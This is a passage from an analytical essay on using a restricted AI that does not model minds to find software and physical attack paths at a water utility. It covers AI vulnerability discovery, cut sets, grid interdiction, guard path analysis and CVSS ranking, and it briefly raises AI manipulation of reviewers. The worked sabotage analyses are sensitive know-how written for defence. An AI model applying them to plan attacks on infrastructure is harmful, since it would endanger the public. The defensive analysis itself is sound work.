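*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to look for unknown flaws in software. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported a flaw with steps to reproduce it, or reported that it had found none. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth pursuing.

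About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine, along with several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed very heavily. A table in the program used the number 65,535 to mean "empty", but a counter elsewhere could actually reach 65,535. Ordinary videos never get near that number, so fuzzing, which makes random changes to them, hardly ever triggers the error.

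Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reported 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

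That percentage may not apply to the other 31,590. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking candidates for review first, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. It also counts already reported flaws as valid findings, along with real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is normally unreachable.

Outside evidence is more mixed. Garrity (2026), writing for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, examined the public list of findings about five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and 202 fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt the validity rate, then 91.4%. The comparison is a weak test because repairs are slow, so many real flaws had not yet been fixed. Reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are a more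 direct example. Of the five its maintainer received, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false.

Even a perfect validity rate would not measure how many flaws the search missed, which is what the utility most needs to know. Some indirect evidence suggests that the number can be large. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser after using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Much of Firefox's code presumably didn't change between those versions, so the older model had probably missed most of the flaws. Nobody yet knows whether the same is true of Mythos Preview.

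None of these models is mind-blind. Carlini and colleagues attribute their skill at finding flaws to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to specific training. A restricted AI built with similar resources would probably do no better, so the results give a rough upper limit on the design's performance. Fuzzers, MulVAL and Revizor give a lower limit, since they work without modelling minds. The FFmpeg flaw suggests that the restricted AI could do much better than these tools. A programmer's intention explains why 65,535 meant "empty", but an AI could find the clash by tracing what the code does with the number.

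### Flaws that a machine can confirm

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. They sent Mozilla 112 reports of such errors found by an earlier model, and all of them were real. Such findings suit the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

Logic flaws have no such general detector, and Carlini and colleagues say their near-perfect check is not available for these flaws. They also report that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For instance, it recognises that a login function should admit only authorised users. An AI that does not model minds would need someone to write down what the code is meant to do.

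How much of the field this affects is uncertain, but Anthropic's November list gives a rough idea. It contains 95 public records from CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws. Grouping them by their one-line descriptions gives:

| What could confirm the flaw | Records |
|---|---|
| A memory-error detector | 66 |
| A check for arithmetic errors or runaway computation | 4 |
| A general rule that outside input must not become a command or reach forbidden files or addresses | 10 |
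| A public standard for certificates, signatures or encryption | 9 |
| A statement of who may do what in that particular program | 6 |

General-purpose detectors would therefore cover about 74% of the list. Another 20% would need rules or standards that people could write once and apply to many programs. Only 6% depend on what a particular program's designers wanted, which is encouraging for the mind-blind design.

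The list probably understates logic flaws, though. Carlini and colleagues favoured memory errors because they are easy to verify and their team knows them well. Much of the list is system software written in C and C++, languages in which such errors are easy to make. Web applications and programs written for one customer, like a utility's billing system, probably have a higher proportion of logic flaws. The logic flaws on the list may also be more serious than average. Excluding a duplicate, nine findings are rated critical, and four of them are in the last three rows of the table.

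The flaw that matters most to the utility is also a logic flaw. The chlorine controller accepts a lethal dose without making any memory error, so AddressSanitizer would not detect the flaw. The AI can detect it using the managers' loss state, but only if it can calculate what the dose does to the water.

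## Searching physical systems for ways to cause loss

To find the overdose, the AI has to trace a software command's effects through the plant, where a pump runs, chlorine enters a tank and the water flows to the town. The search has the same parts as before, but the actions are now things like breaking a pump or cutting a cable, and the AI checks for a loss by calculating what then happens to the water. Engineers have long made such calculations to prevent accidents, and in the late 1970s nuclear analysts adapted them to analyze sabotage.

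### Cut sets

A fault tree breaks a loss down into the failures that would cause it. A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the loss. It is minimal if every failure in the group is needed for the group to cause the loss.

Suppose the loss state is low pressure at the fire hydrants, and the pressure depends on six components: the outlet main (M), a water tower (T), two pumps (P₁ and P₂), the connection to the electricity grid (G) and a diesel generator (D). Either the tower or the pumps can keep up the pressure. One pump is enough, and it can run on either source of power. If each letter means that the component has failed, the hydrants lose pressure when

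M or [T and ((P₁ and P₂) or (G and D))].

There are three minimal cut sets: {M}, {T, P₁, P₂} and {T, G, D}.

To rule out the loss, the utility has to protect at least one component from each cut set. It must protect the outlet main, which is a cut set by itself. Protecting the tower as well covers the other two cut sets, so an attacker could wreck both pumps and both power supplies without emptying the hydrants. If the tower is too exposed to protect, the utility can instead protect the main, one pump and one power supply. A computer can find all such groups by negating the tree, as Sandia National Laboratories' *An Introduction to Vital Area Identification* (2005) describes. Negation turns every "and" into "or", every "or" into "and", and every "failed" into "protected".

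Real trees are much larger. One reactor model in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) has only 249 basic failures but more than two million cut sets. Industrial tools can handle tens of thousands of basic failures, but according to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), they use a cutoff that discards some of the cut sets. This makes sense for accidents if the discarded sets are the unlikely ones. If the tower and each pump fail independently on 1% of days, all three will be out on one day in a million. But those odds don't apply to a saboteur, who can choose to break all three on the same day. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues make the general point about safety analysis in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006) that a system with a very low chance of random failure may not survive an intelligent attack. An AI that started from a plant's safety study would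 therefore need the list of cut sets from before the cutoff.

### From components to rooms

Nuclear plants use cut sets to decide which rooms to guard. Varnado, in *Vital Area Identification for Nuclear Facilities*, describes the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Regulators define an unacceptable release of radiation.
2. Analysts build a tree of the malicious acts that could cause one.
3. They remove acts that the assumed attackers couldn't carry out.
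4. They replace each remaining act with the places where someone could do it.
5. They solve the tree for the groups of places that an attacker would have to enter, and for the groups that the plant could protect to stop every attack.

The plant then chooses one of the protective groups, perhaps the cheapest or the one that hinders operators least. Williams, Clark and colleagues (2023) explain that analysts can reuse much of a plant's accident analysis because sabotage and accidents lead to the same kinds of release. But Varnado tells them to add events that someone could cause on purpose even though they are practically impossible by accident, and to check whether an act in one room could disable equipment in the next.

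Replacing components with places changes the water plant's cut sets. An attacker can cut the grid connection outside the fence, so Varnado's method would treat that connection as already lost. The cut sets are then {M}, {T, P₁, P₂} and {T, D}. If both pumps and the generator are in the pump house, the last two cut sets become the same pair of places, the tower and the pump house. The second pump makes an accidental loss of pressure much less likely, but it gives little protection against an attacker inside the pump house.

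The method needs very little psychology. Varnado and Whitehead (2008), in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees*, say that if cutting the cables in a tray would disable vital equipment, analysts may not leave out the tray because they think an attacker wouldn't recognise it. Varnado also has analysts consider the attacker's abilities only after they build the tree, so the tree remains valid if officials change their minds about who might attack.

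### The worst attack on a power grid

A fault tree treats a loss as something that either happens or doesn't, but an attack on a power grid can black out one street or half a country. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, therefore looked for the attack that does the most damage. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, the problem is

max over x in X of [ min over y in Y(x) of c·y ].

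Here *x* is an attack plan, a list of the components the attacker disables, and X contains every plan within the attacker's resources. Y(x) contains the ways the operator could run what is left of the grid, and *y* is one of them. The product c·y is the cost of generating power plus a penalty for unmet demand. The inner part finds the operator's cheapest response to each attack, and the outer part finds the attack whose cheapest response costs the most.

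The attacker in this formula seeks only to maximize the defender's loss, as the defender measures it. A real attacker might prefer to hit a famous building or collect a ransom, but could not cause a loss greater than this maximum with the same resources. The attacker, like Dolev and Yao's saboteur, stands for a set of possibilities, which an AI that does not model minds can search with algebra.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a made-up grid with 69 power lines. They assumed that attackers could cut four lines and the defender could make eight invulnerable, and they counted each megawatt-hour that customers didn't receive as a $1,000 loss.

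| Defence | Cost per hour of the worst remaining attack |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the original worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The best defence included only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. Protecting all four left the grid open to an attack that cost almost 28% more. The harm comes from combinations of lines, so ranking lines individually would be a poor way to choose which to protect.

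Combinations also make the search hard. There are 864,501 ways to choose four lines out of 69, which a computer could check one by one. For 1,000 components, the number is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion.

At one simulation per second, checking every combination of up to four components would take about 1,300 years, and allowing a fifth component would multiply the number of combinations by about 200.

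*Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) avoided this by ruling out many attacks at once. Its program simulates one attack and records how much power each surviving line carries. It uses these flows to calculate an upper limit on the damage from every other attack, then simulates the attack with the highest limit. It repeats this until the damage from the worst attack it has found is close enough to the highest remaining limit. The program took about an hour on a personal computer to analyse a regional US grid with about 6,000 lines.

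The limits assume that repairing a component never makes a blackout worse, which isn't always true. Suppose two lines connect the same two places and electricity divides equally between them. One can carry 100 megawatts and the other only 10. When the small line is out of service, 100 megawatts can get through, but repairing it cuts that to 20, because the small line is full when each carries 10. Salmeron and his co-authors ran thousands of rounds without finding a case that broke their limits, which is reassuring but isn't a proof. A failure of this assumption is more dangerous than a failure of MulVAL's similar assumption about networks, because the program can miss the worst attack, whereas MulVAL only reports a path that doesn't work.

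The answer also depends on how people define the loss. In the 2004 study, Salmeron and colleagues compared two attacks by a team of six on a smaller test grid. Cutting six lines blacked out 1,373 megawatts of demand. Destroying a substation and cutting three lines blacked out only 1,258 megawatts, but they assumed that replacing transformers would take 768 hours and repairing a line would take 72, so the substation attack did more harm in total. When they had the program count all the energy lost until repairs were finished, it found a third attack that lost 557,712 megawatt-hours. Making the two substations in that attack invulnerable reduced the loss from the worst attack they could find to 272,160 megawatt-hours.

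In 2009 Salmeron and colleagues argued for leaving motives out because nobody can know an attacker's exact motivation beforehand, and a defence based on a wrong guess might overlook a devastating attack. This reasoning fits the mind-blind design very well, but the model still needs a limit on the size of the attack. Brown and colleagues limit one example to the number of squads that terrorists could form, according to intelligence reports. In another, they doubt that a group could hit more than ten substations in a region at once, which is partly a judgement about what people would organise themselves to do. They also recommend running the model for a range of attack sizes when the defender is unsure, which makes the result depend less on any one guess.

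### Paths past the guards

The grid models assume that an attacker can reach any component that nobody has protected. At a guarded site, the intruder also has to finish before the guards arrive. Path analysis calculates the probability of interruption, the chance that guards reach the intruder in time. JAEA (2014), Japan's atomic energy agency, sets out the standard calculation, which can be written as

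P(interruption) = Σᵢ [(1 − D₁) × … × (1 − Dᵢ₋₁)] × Dᵢ × Cᵢ × Rᵢ.

Dᵢ is the chance that barrier *i* detects the intruder. Cᵢ is the chance that the guard on duty reads the alarm correctly and contacts the response force. Rᵢ is the chance that the force, alerted by that barrier's alarm, arrives before the intruder finishes. The product in square brackets is the chance that every earlier barrier missed the intruder.

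With invented numbers, a path to the chlorine controller might have three barriers:

| Barrier | Chance of detection | Time the intruder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 200 seconds |
| Door | 0.8 | 120 seconds |
| Control cabinet | 0.9 | 30 seconds |

If the guards always notice an alarm and take exactly 100 seconds to respond, an alarm at the fence or the door is early enough, but one at the cabinet is too late. The probability of interruption is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9. If the guards take 150 seconds, only an alarm at the fence is early enough, and the probability falls to 0.5. The excellent sensor on the cabinet makes no difference in either case.

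Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise on an imaginary site, has a similar pattern. Cutting the guards' response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the probability of interruption from 0.54 to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99.

A site has many paths, and its score is the lowest probability on any of them. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) describes this as a conservative assumption that the adversary can identify the weakest path. A computer only has to find the minimum, and if the site is simple, it can examine every path, according to *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*. The delay times reflect the attacker's abilities, since a wall that delays a teenager for an hour may delay a trained team for two minutes. According to Wyss and Hendrickson, analysts usually assume a very capable intruder and often use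 unrealistically short times, with little regard for the effects of stress or of doing several hard tasks in a row. Using short times errs on the side of safety, and it means the AI does not have to model how stress affects an intruder.

The guards are harder to classify because they are people inside the model. JAEA represents their errors and arrival times as probability distributions. According to Sandia's notes, older simulations gave guards fixed rules of the form "if alarm X do Y", and their developers knew that human decisions mattered but didn't know how to model them.

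A distribution of response times probably shouldn't count as a modelled mind. It contains no beliefs or goals, and an AI could not use it to manipulate anyone or to work out what reassures a reviewer. The ban on representing minds would allow it, as it allows a failure rate for a pump. But the distribution describes guards only under the conditions in which they were measured. If an intruder sets off the fence alarm ten times on a windy night, the guard may assume that the wind caused those alarms and the eleventh. An AI that draws each response time independently would miss this attack unless someone had measured how guards respond after repeated false alarms.

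### What the simulation leaves out

A search of software can often take its list of possible actions from the machine, because a processor accepts a fixed set of instructions and someone on the internet can affect a server only by sending it messages. Nobody can write a complete list for a pump, which a person can heat, flood, block or shake to any degree and in any order. Even a finished search of a pump house covers only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to include.

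Testing is also harder, because a simulated plant is a simplification of the real one, whereas a copy of a program usually behaves like the original. The plant's drawings may also be out of date, so Varnado wants people to walk through it and check where everything is. The 2004 grid model leaves out the cascading failures that can follow an attack, some of the electrical behaviour of the lines, and attacks on the control computers. Salmeron and his co-authors later defended leaving out cascades, arguing that operators can recover from one in hours or days, while replacing transformers can take weeks or months. That is reasonable for finding the costliest long outage, but not for protecting a hospital that can't go two hours without power.

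Heat, sound and radiation can connect parts that look separate on a drawing. The tree for the hydrants does not include temperature. If one fan cools the controllers for both pumps, losing the fan may stop both, and the tree omits the cut set {T, fan}. In 2016, a test of the fire-suppression system at an ING Bank data centre in Bucharest was so loud that it damaged hard drives and took the bank's services offline for hours. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a candidate received 4,096 extra votes because one bit in a computer's memory had flipped, and the usual explanation is a cosmic ray. A search that assumes memory keeps its contents would not find that error.

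The ban on modeling minds doesn't prevent an AI from finding these connections, because none of them involves a mind. The AI could check every pair of components in the plant for something they share, such as a room, an air supply or a vibrating floor. It may improve most on a team of engineers in this task, because engineers tend to know one kind of equipment well. But it would have no way to confirm that its list was complete.

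Sometimes the utility can find the most harm possible without listing any actions. Before building a tree, Varnado's analysts work out what would happen if all of a radioactive material escaped. If even that would be acceptable, they don't need to consider how anyone might release it. The utility could do the same with chlorine. Suppose the dosing system draws on a container holding 10 kilograms of chlorine and feeds a tank of 5 million litres. Emptying the container would add 2 milligrams per litre. If the water already contains 1 milligram per litre, the total is 3, below the limit of 4. The total stays below the limit whatever happens to the controller, even through a software flaw nobody has found, as long as the chlorine mixes evenly and nobody refills the container or brings more.

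Where no such limit exists, the speed of the simulator matters. Nevius and Prescott (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Physical Security Using EMRALD and MAAP*, used machine learning to speed up a reactor simulator for studying attacks. One run can take tens of minutes, and an analysis may need millions of results. Their tool runs the simulator at widely spaced settings first, then adds settings in between wherever neighbouring results differ by more than a chosen amount. A simple learned model fills in the rest in microseconds. For an industrial partner's reactor, they varied when one set of pumps started and stopped, and when another pump started. Preparing the model took about five days on a 32-core machine.

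This is much more modest than the AI searches of software. People chose the three variables, and the learned model estimates how an attack would turn out instead of discovering new attacks. The model is also better suited to estimating average risk than to finding the worst case. If two neighbouring settings give similar results, it treats everything between them as similar too. Nevius and Prescott acknowledge that it can miss sharp peaks, although they haven't seen any in this application. A search for ways to cause loss would need to find those peaks. It could use the fast model to find promising attacks and the slow simulator to confirm them, but it would miss any peak that the fast model had smoothed away.

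The maximum number of runs also grows rapidly with the number of variables. At the finest spacing in this example, three variables need at most 17³ = 4,913 runs, but ten would need up to 17¹⁰, or about two trillion.

### The design basis threat

Every physical search also needs a limit on the attacker's tools, since enough explosives can destroy any component. Nuclear regulators set the limit with a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to withstand. Varnado's analysts use this description to remove acts from the tree, and path analysts use it to set delay times. A probability of interruption of 0.99 therefore applies only to attackers who fit the description.

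Officials write this description from intelligence about real people. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* characterises a potential adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities. Officials first exclude adversaries who couldn't cause an unacceptable release. They may then exclude those who seem to have neither the motivation nor the intention, although the guidance urges caution with highly capable adversaries. According to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, the US nuclear regulator has one design basis threat for sabotage and another for theft. Its staff review the intelligence behind them every 12 months, and most of their analysis isn't public.

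Money and politics also affect the result. Officials can assume stronger attackers because the intelligence is uncertain, or weaker ones because protection costs too much. The government is mainly responsible for attackers above the chosen level, so the description may leave out a seriously dangerous attacker because somebody else is supposed to handle it.

The IAEA guidance differs most clearly from a capability-only model in how it combines attackers. Suppose one known group has heavy weapons and another has an accomplice on the staff. A cryptographer would assume a single attacker with both, since a defence that stops this attacker stops each group. Under the guidance, officials should not combine the most extreme features unless they could realistically occur together. This can save a great deal of money, but someone has to make a judgement about people, namely whether an armed group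 could recruit an employee.

The utility doesn't have to give such a document to the AI. Once the AI has reported the weakest attacker who can reach each loss state, officials can compare the results with their secret description. If the description changes, they can repeat the comparison without repeating the search. This approach also suits equipment that lasts for decades. The IAEA guidance notes that designing a new site for stronger attackers than current intelligence suggests may be cheaper in the long run, because adding protection later can be expensive.

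Threat intelligence is still useful for listing the tools an attacker could use. The guidance mentions drone attacks from a distance, which an engineer listing ways to break a pump twenty years ago might well have left out. But the AI needs to know only the drone's range and how much it can carry, and the utility can supply both without saying who has used drones.

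## Whether ranking findings brings the attacker back in

The searches will give the utility more attack paths than it can close, so it has to decide which to close first. Open-source maintainers already have this problem on a much larger scale. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Severity is how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, regardless of how likely that is.

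Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The backlog has grown since then. Maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities by May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and 629 of 5,087 by 2 November, according to Anthropic. The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unfixed roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the company that Garrity writes for, gives a much lower figure, 217, because it counts only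 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger.

People also need to choose which findings to check first, before anyone knows which are real, because human reviewers are scarce. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this shortage as the bottleneck. The search may also need an order. Anthropic offers security teams a tool that identifies potential targets of attack in a program's code and has the AI search those parts first, so a guess about attackers could affect what the AI finds at all.

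If the utility dealt with findings in the order they arrived, it would need no opinion about attackers, but a flaw in an office printer could delay the repair of the chlorine controller.

### Four grades of input

Everything that goes into a ranking can be sorted into four grades, from the least knowledge of attackers to the most:

1. **Physical or computational fact.** The controller accepts any dose it receives.
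2. **Human-set value.** Safe drinking water is worth 100 and the billing records are worth 10.
3. **Statistics of past attacks.** Attackers used this flaw against 300 companies last month.
4. **Inference about goals and beliefs.** Extortionists will go for the billing records because they expect the utility to pay.

An AI that does not model minds can establish facts for itself and take the asset values people set as given. It could also use attack statistics without representing anyone's goals, much as it could use a distribution of guards' response times, but the utility would then have an attacker-aware system. Only inferring goals and beliefs requires the kind of model that the ban excludes.

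A single number often mixes several grades. For example, an input can be a plain fact while its weight in the ranking comes from somebody's opinion about attackers.

### What the code can settle

Most programs include components that other people wrote, and a scanner that matches names and versions will list every known flaw in them. In *CAPE*, Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) examined 30 open-source applications for which a scanner had listed 6,138 flaws. They mapped which code calls which and looked for a route from each program's starting points to the faulty component. They found no route for 43.3% of the flaws. The share was 53% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, which tend to install many tools that the finished program never uses, and 27% in Python projects.

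This is a computational fact, and it can remove a lot of work without any theory of attackers. But it isn't quite the fact the utility needs. A program may choose which code to load while it runs, and a map made beforehand can miss that, so Podder and colleagues lower the score of an unreachable flaw instead of discarding it. Also, a component counts as reachable if the program can run it, even if an outsider can't make it misbehave. An attack path from the internet to a loss state is better evidence.

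CAPE combines reachability with other inputs:

score = 0.318 × severity + 0.261 × reachability + 0.227 × code evidence + 0.193 × centrality.

Severity is a standard score divided by ten. Code evidence depends largely on whether the installed copy contains the faulty lines, and centrality measures how much of the program is connected to the component. One flaw in a text-template library had values of 0.98, 1, 1 and 0.82, so it scored 0.96 and ranked first among the 161 flaws in its application.

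The weights come from a table of judgements about how important each input is relative to every other. Podder and colleagues use records and predictions of real attacks only as rankings to compare with their own. So apart from whatever goes into the severity score, CAPE needs only facts about the software and human judgements about how to combine them.

The combining rules can still go wrong. CAPE multiplies the score of most unreachable flaws by 0.4, then raises any flaw whose faulty lines are present to at least 0.8. Since 0.4 times a score can't exceed 0.4, the second rule always cancels the first when both apply. One unreachable flaw in the same application fell to 0.23 and then rose to 0.8, which put it in 17th place.

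On average, the first flaw that was both reachable and confirmed in the code came in position 3.4 in CAPE's ranking and 16.9 in a ranking by severity. But reachability and code evidence make up almost half the weight in CAPE's score, and the test also uses them to define which flaws should rank first. Podder and colleagues acknowledge this problem and attribute it to the lack of flaws labelled by analysts. The result shows that CAPE ranks the flaws it was designed to prioritise near the top, but not whether the utility would prevent more attacks by following the ranking.

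Centrality seems the least useful input for the utility, because the routine that sets the chlorine dose may be a small program that almost nothing else depends on. The loss states already show that the routine is important.

### How much an attacker can control

Two reachable flaws of the same type can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, aim to rank flaws while assuming as little as possible about the attacker's goal. They work out the domain of control, the set of values an attacker can give to a quantity such as the number of bytes a faulty program writes into memory.

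Their example is a short program that has reserved 256 bytes for a message and contains two flaws:

- If the input is too short, a subtraction goes below zero and wraps round to a number close to 2⁶⁴. The program tries to write that many bytes and crashes.
- If the input is too long, the attacker can make the program write between 257 and 296 bytes. The extra 1 to 40 bytes contain data of the attacker's choosing, and can replace the address that tells the program what to run next.

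In both cases the attacker can obtain exactly 40 different sizes, so counting the possible values can't separate the flaws. Lacombe and Bardin therefore give each value *n* a weight ω(n) and calculate

control = (sum of ω over the values the attacker can obtain) / (sum of ω over all possible values).

They make ω proportional to 1/n, where *n* is the size of the overflow, so that small overflows count for more. The first flaw then scores almost 0 and the second 0.084.

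The domain of control is a fact about the program. The weight is partly a fact about the program, because useful data such as return addresses tends to be nearby in memory. But the weight also reflects a preference for taking over a program instead of crashing it, which not every attacker shares. If the program controls chlorine dosing, a crash may be enough for an attacker who wants untreated water to reach the town.

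The utility can avoid this guess by using its loss states. For each size that an attacker can obtain, the AI can simulate what happens to the water. If the program restarts by itself within a minute, the crash causes no loss. If an engineer has to drive out and restart it, the chlorine may stay too low for more than four hours, which is a loss state. The ranking then depends on what the managers value and how the plant works.

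Lacombe and Bardin compared their scores with their own manual analysis of real flaws. Twelve of the flaws also had standard severity scores. Their method put all 12 in the same broad category as the manual analysis, while the standard scores matched on six. The test was small, and the same people designed the method and did the manual analysis. Their work did correct an earlier mistake by others, who had thought that a flaw in U-Boot, a program that starts up devices, let an attacker write anywhere in memory. The flaw actually gives an attacker no more power than another flaw that can only crash the device.

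### Inside a severity score

The standard scores come from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams, maintains. Version 3.1 gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. For a flaw that affects only the component containing it, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation as

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

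C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other abbreviations describe where the attack can come from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). The base score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

Suppose anyone on the internet can read all the utility's billing records, without a password or any help from a user, but can't change or delete them. Confidentiality is 0.56, and integrity and availability are 0, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

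The organisation that uses the software can then adjust the score for how much it cares about confidentiality. A low rating multiplies C by 0.5 and a high one multiplies it by 1.5:

| Importance of confidentiality | Impact | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.80 | 5.7 | Medium |
| Medium | 3.60 | 7.5 | High |
| High | 5.39 | 9.3 | Critical |

This is a human-set value, and anyone who reads the full score can see that somebody set it.

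The exploitability part is less transparent. Whether an attack works over a network is a fact, but how much that affects the score is a choice. A network attack gets a factor of 0.85, and one that requires touching the device gets 0.2. Changing the factor from 0.85 to 0.2 would reduce the score in the example from 7.5 to 4.6. FIRST justifies the difference by assuming that more potential attackers can reach a flaw over a network. That is probably right for the billing records, but it is much less clear for the chlorine, since someone who wants to poison this town may be willing to break in to reach the device.

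Similarly, the score falls to 6.5 if a user has to do something before the attack works. That factor concerns users rather than attackers, but the utility might want a different factor if its staff open every attachment they receive.

Another optional part, exploit code maturity, explicitly concerns attackers. FIRST says it measures how likely an attack is, based on whether working attack code exists and is being used. If nobody has published attack code, the 7.5 score falls to 6.9, which lowers the severity from high to medium.

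Version 4.0 puts such information in a separate threat group. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* assumes the highest severity when threat information is missing, so the mind-blind design can leave this group empty. But leaving it empty means assuming that every flaw is equally threatened, the assumption that reversed the order of the chlorine and the billing records in the first section. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding threat information, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS does not measure risk.

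Leaving out the threat group also doesn't remove opinions about attackers from the base score. For version 3.1, a group of experts sorted real flaws into severity levels, and FIRST then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly matched the experts' ratings. NIST (2022) later evaluated how well the equation captured its maintainers' expert opinion. Nobody derived the formula's coefficients of 6.42 and 8.22 from real-world measurements. Some of the experts' opinion was presumably about damage and some about who would attack, and nobody can now separate the two, as with the manager who raised the hydrants from 60 to 80.

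### Trading losses against hours

The utility could write its own formula, using only asset values and feasibility. This removes the experts' opinions, but it runs into a more basic problem. Suppose the AI reports two unrelated findings:

| Finding | Loss | Effort to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| B | 40 | 10 hours |

The managers supply the losses, and the software estimates the hours. Neither figure includes a judgment about what attackers want. But the utility can fix only one finding this month, and to choose by expected loss it has to decide how much the extra 990 hours should count.

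Let S(t) be the share of attackers who can spend at least *t* hours. If an attacker exploits whatever flaw remains and is within reach, the expected loss from leaving A open is 100 × S(1,000), and from leaving B open it is 40 × S(10). A should come first only if

S(1,000) / S(10) > 40/100.

In other words, more than 40% of the attackers who can spend 10 hours must also be able to spend 1,000. That is a claim about attackers, and its truth can't be determined from the software or the list of assets.

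A formula that doesn't mention attackers makes the same kind of claim without stating it. Here are three simple ones, with the share that each implies:

| Ranking rule | A | B | Implied share able to spend 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 100 | 40 | 100% |
| Loss ÷ log₁₀(hours) | 33 | 40 | 33% |
| Loss ÷ hours | 0.1 | 4 | 1% |

An engineer might choose the logarithm because it looks reasonable on a chart. The engineer would then have ranked B first by assuming that a third of the attackers can afford A.

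With a reliable count of criminal groups and their staff, S(t) would be a statistic rather than a claim about minds. In practice, the share also depends on how many attackers think a small town's water is worth 1,000 hours of paid work. Assuming that attackers exploit whatever they can is a further simplification, since someone who can easily afford A may want only what B offers.

The hours can also change quickly. Help Net Security reports that in less than a day, and with under $2,000 of computing, Anthropic turned a known Linux kernel flaw into a working attack that gives full control of a machine. If AI cut the effort for A from 1,000 hours to 10, A would rank first whatever the utility believed about attackers.

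Instead of choosing a formula, the AI can report the 40% threshold, so that people only have to decide whether the true share is higher or lower. They may find this hard, but if the threshold were 2%, they might agree at once.

### Leaving some findings unranked

A partial order avoids the question by ranking two findings only when the answer is clear. One finding comes before another if it causes at least as much loss, takes no more effort, and differs in at least one of these. Suppose finding C would cause a loss of 30 and take 50 hours. B comes before C because B does more damage and anyone who can spend 50 hours can also spend 10. A is not ranked against either B or C.

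A partial order can be useful even with only two measures. If the losses and efforts of 1,000 findings were unrelated, it would rank about half of all pairs. On average, only seven or eight findings would have nothing ranked above them, so those would be an obvious place to start.

The partial order quickly becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If the AI kept time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment separate, as the Common Criteria does, there would be six measures including loss. With unrelated values, the partial order would rank only one pair in 32, and about 270 of the 1,000 findings would have no finding ranked above them. Real findings may be even harder to rank, because people tend to guard valuable things more carefully, so causing a larger loss often takes more effort. Lacombe and Bardin describe an earlier tool, KOOBE, that compared memory flaws using a strict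 partial order and couldn't have ranked any two of the flaws in their case study.

Even where a partial order gives an answer, it doesn't account for some attackers. B comes before C if they are equally attractive apart from the effort involved. But if C exposes a celebrity's water bills, someone may spend 50 hours on C and ignore B. The order is safe in the narrower sense that anyone able to exploit C could have done more damage by exploiting B. This compares the worst that could happen in each case, which raises the question of which attacker to assume.

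### Whether the worst case is an adversary

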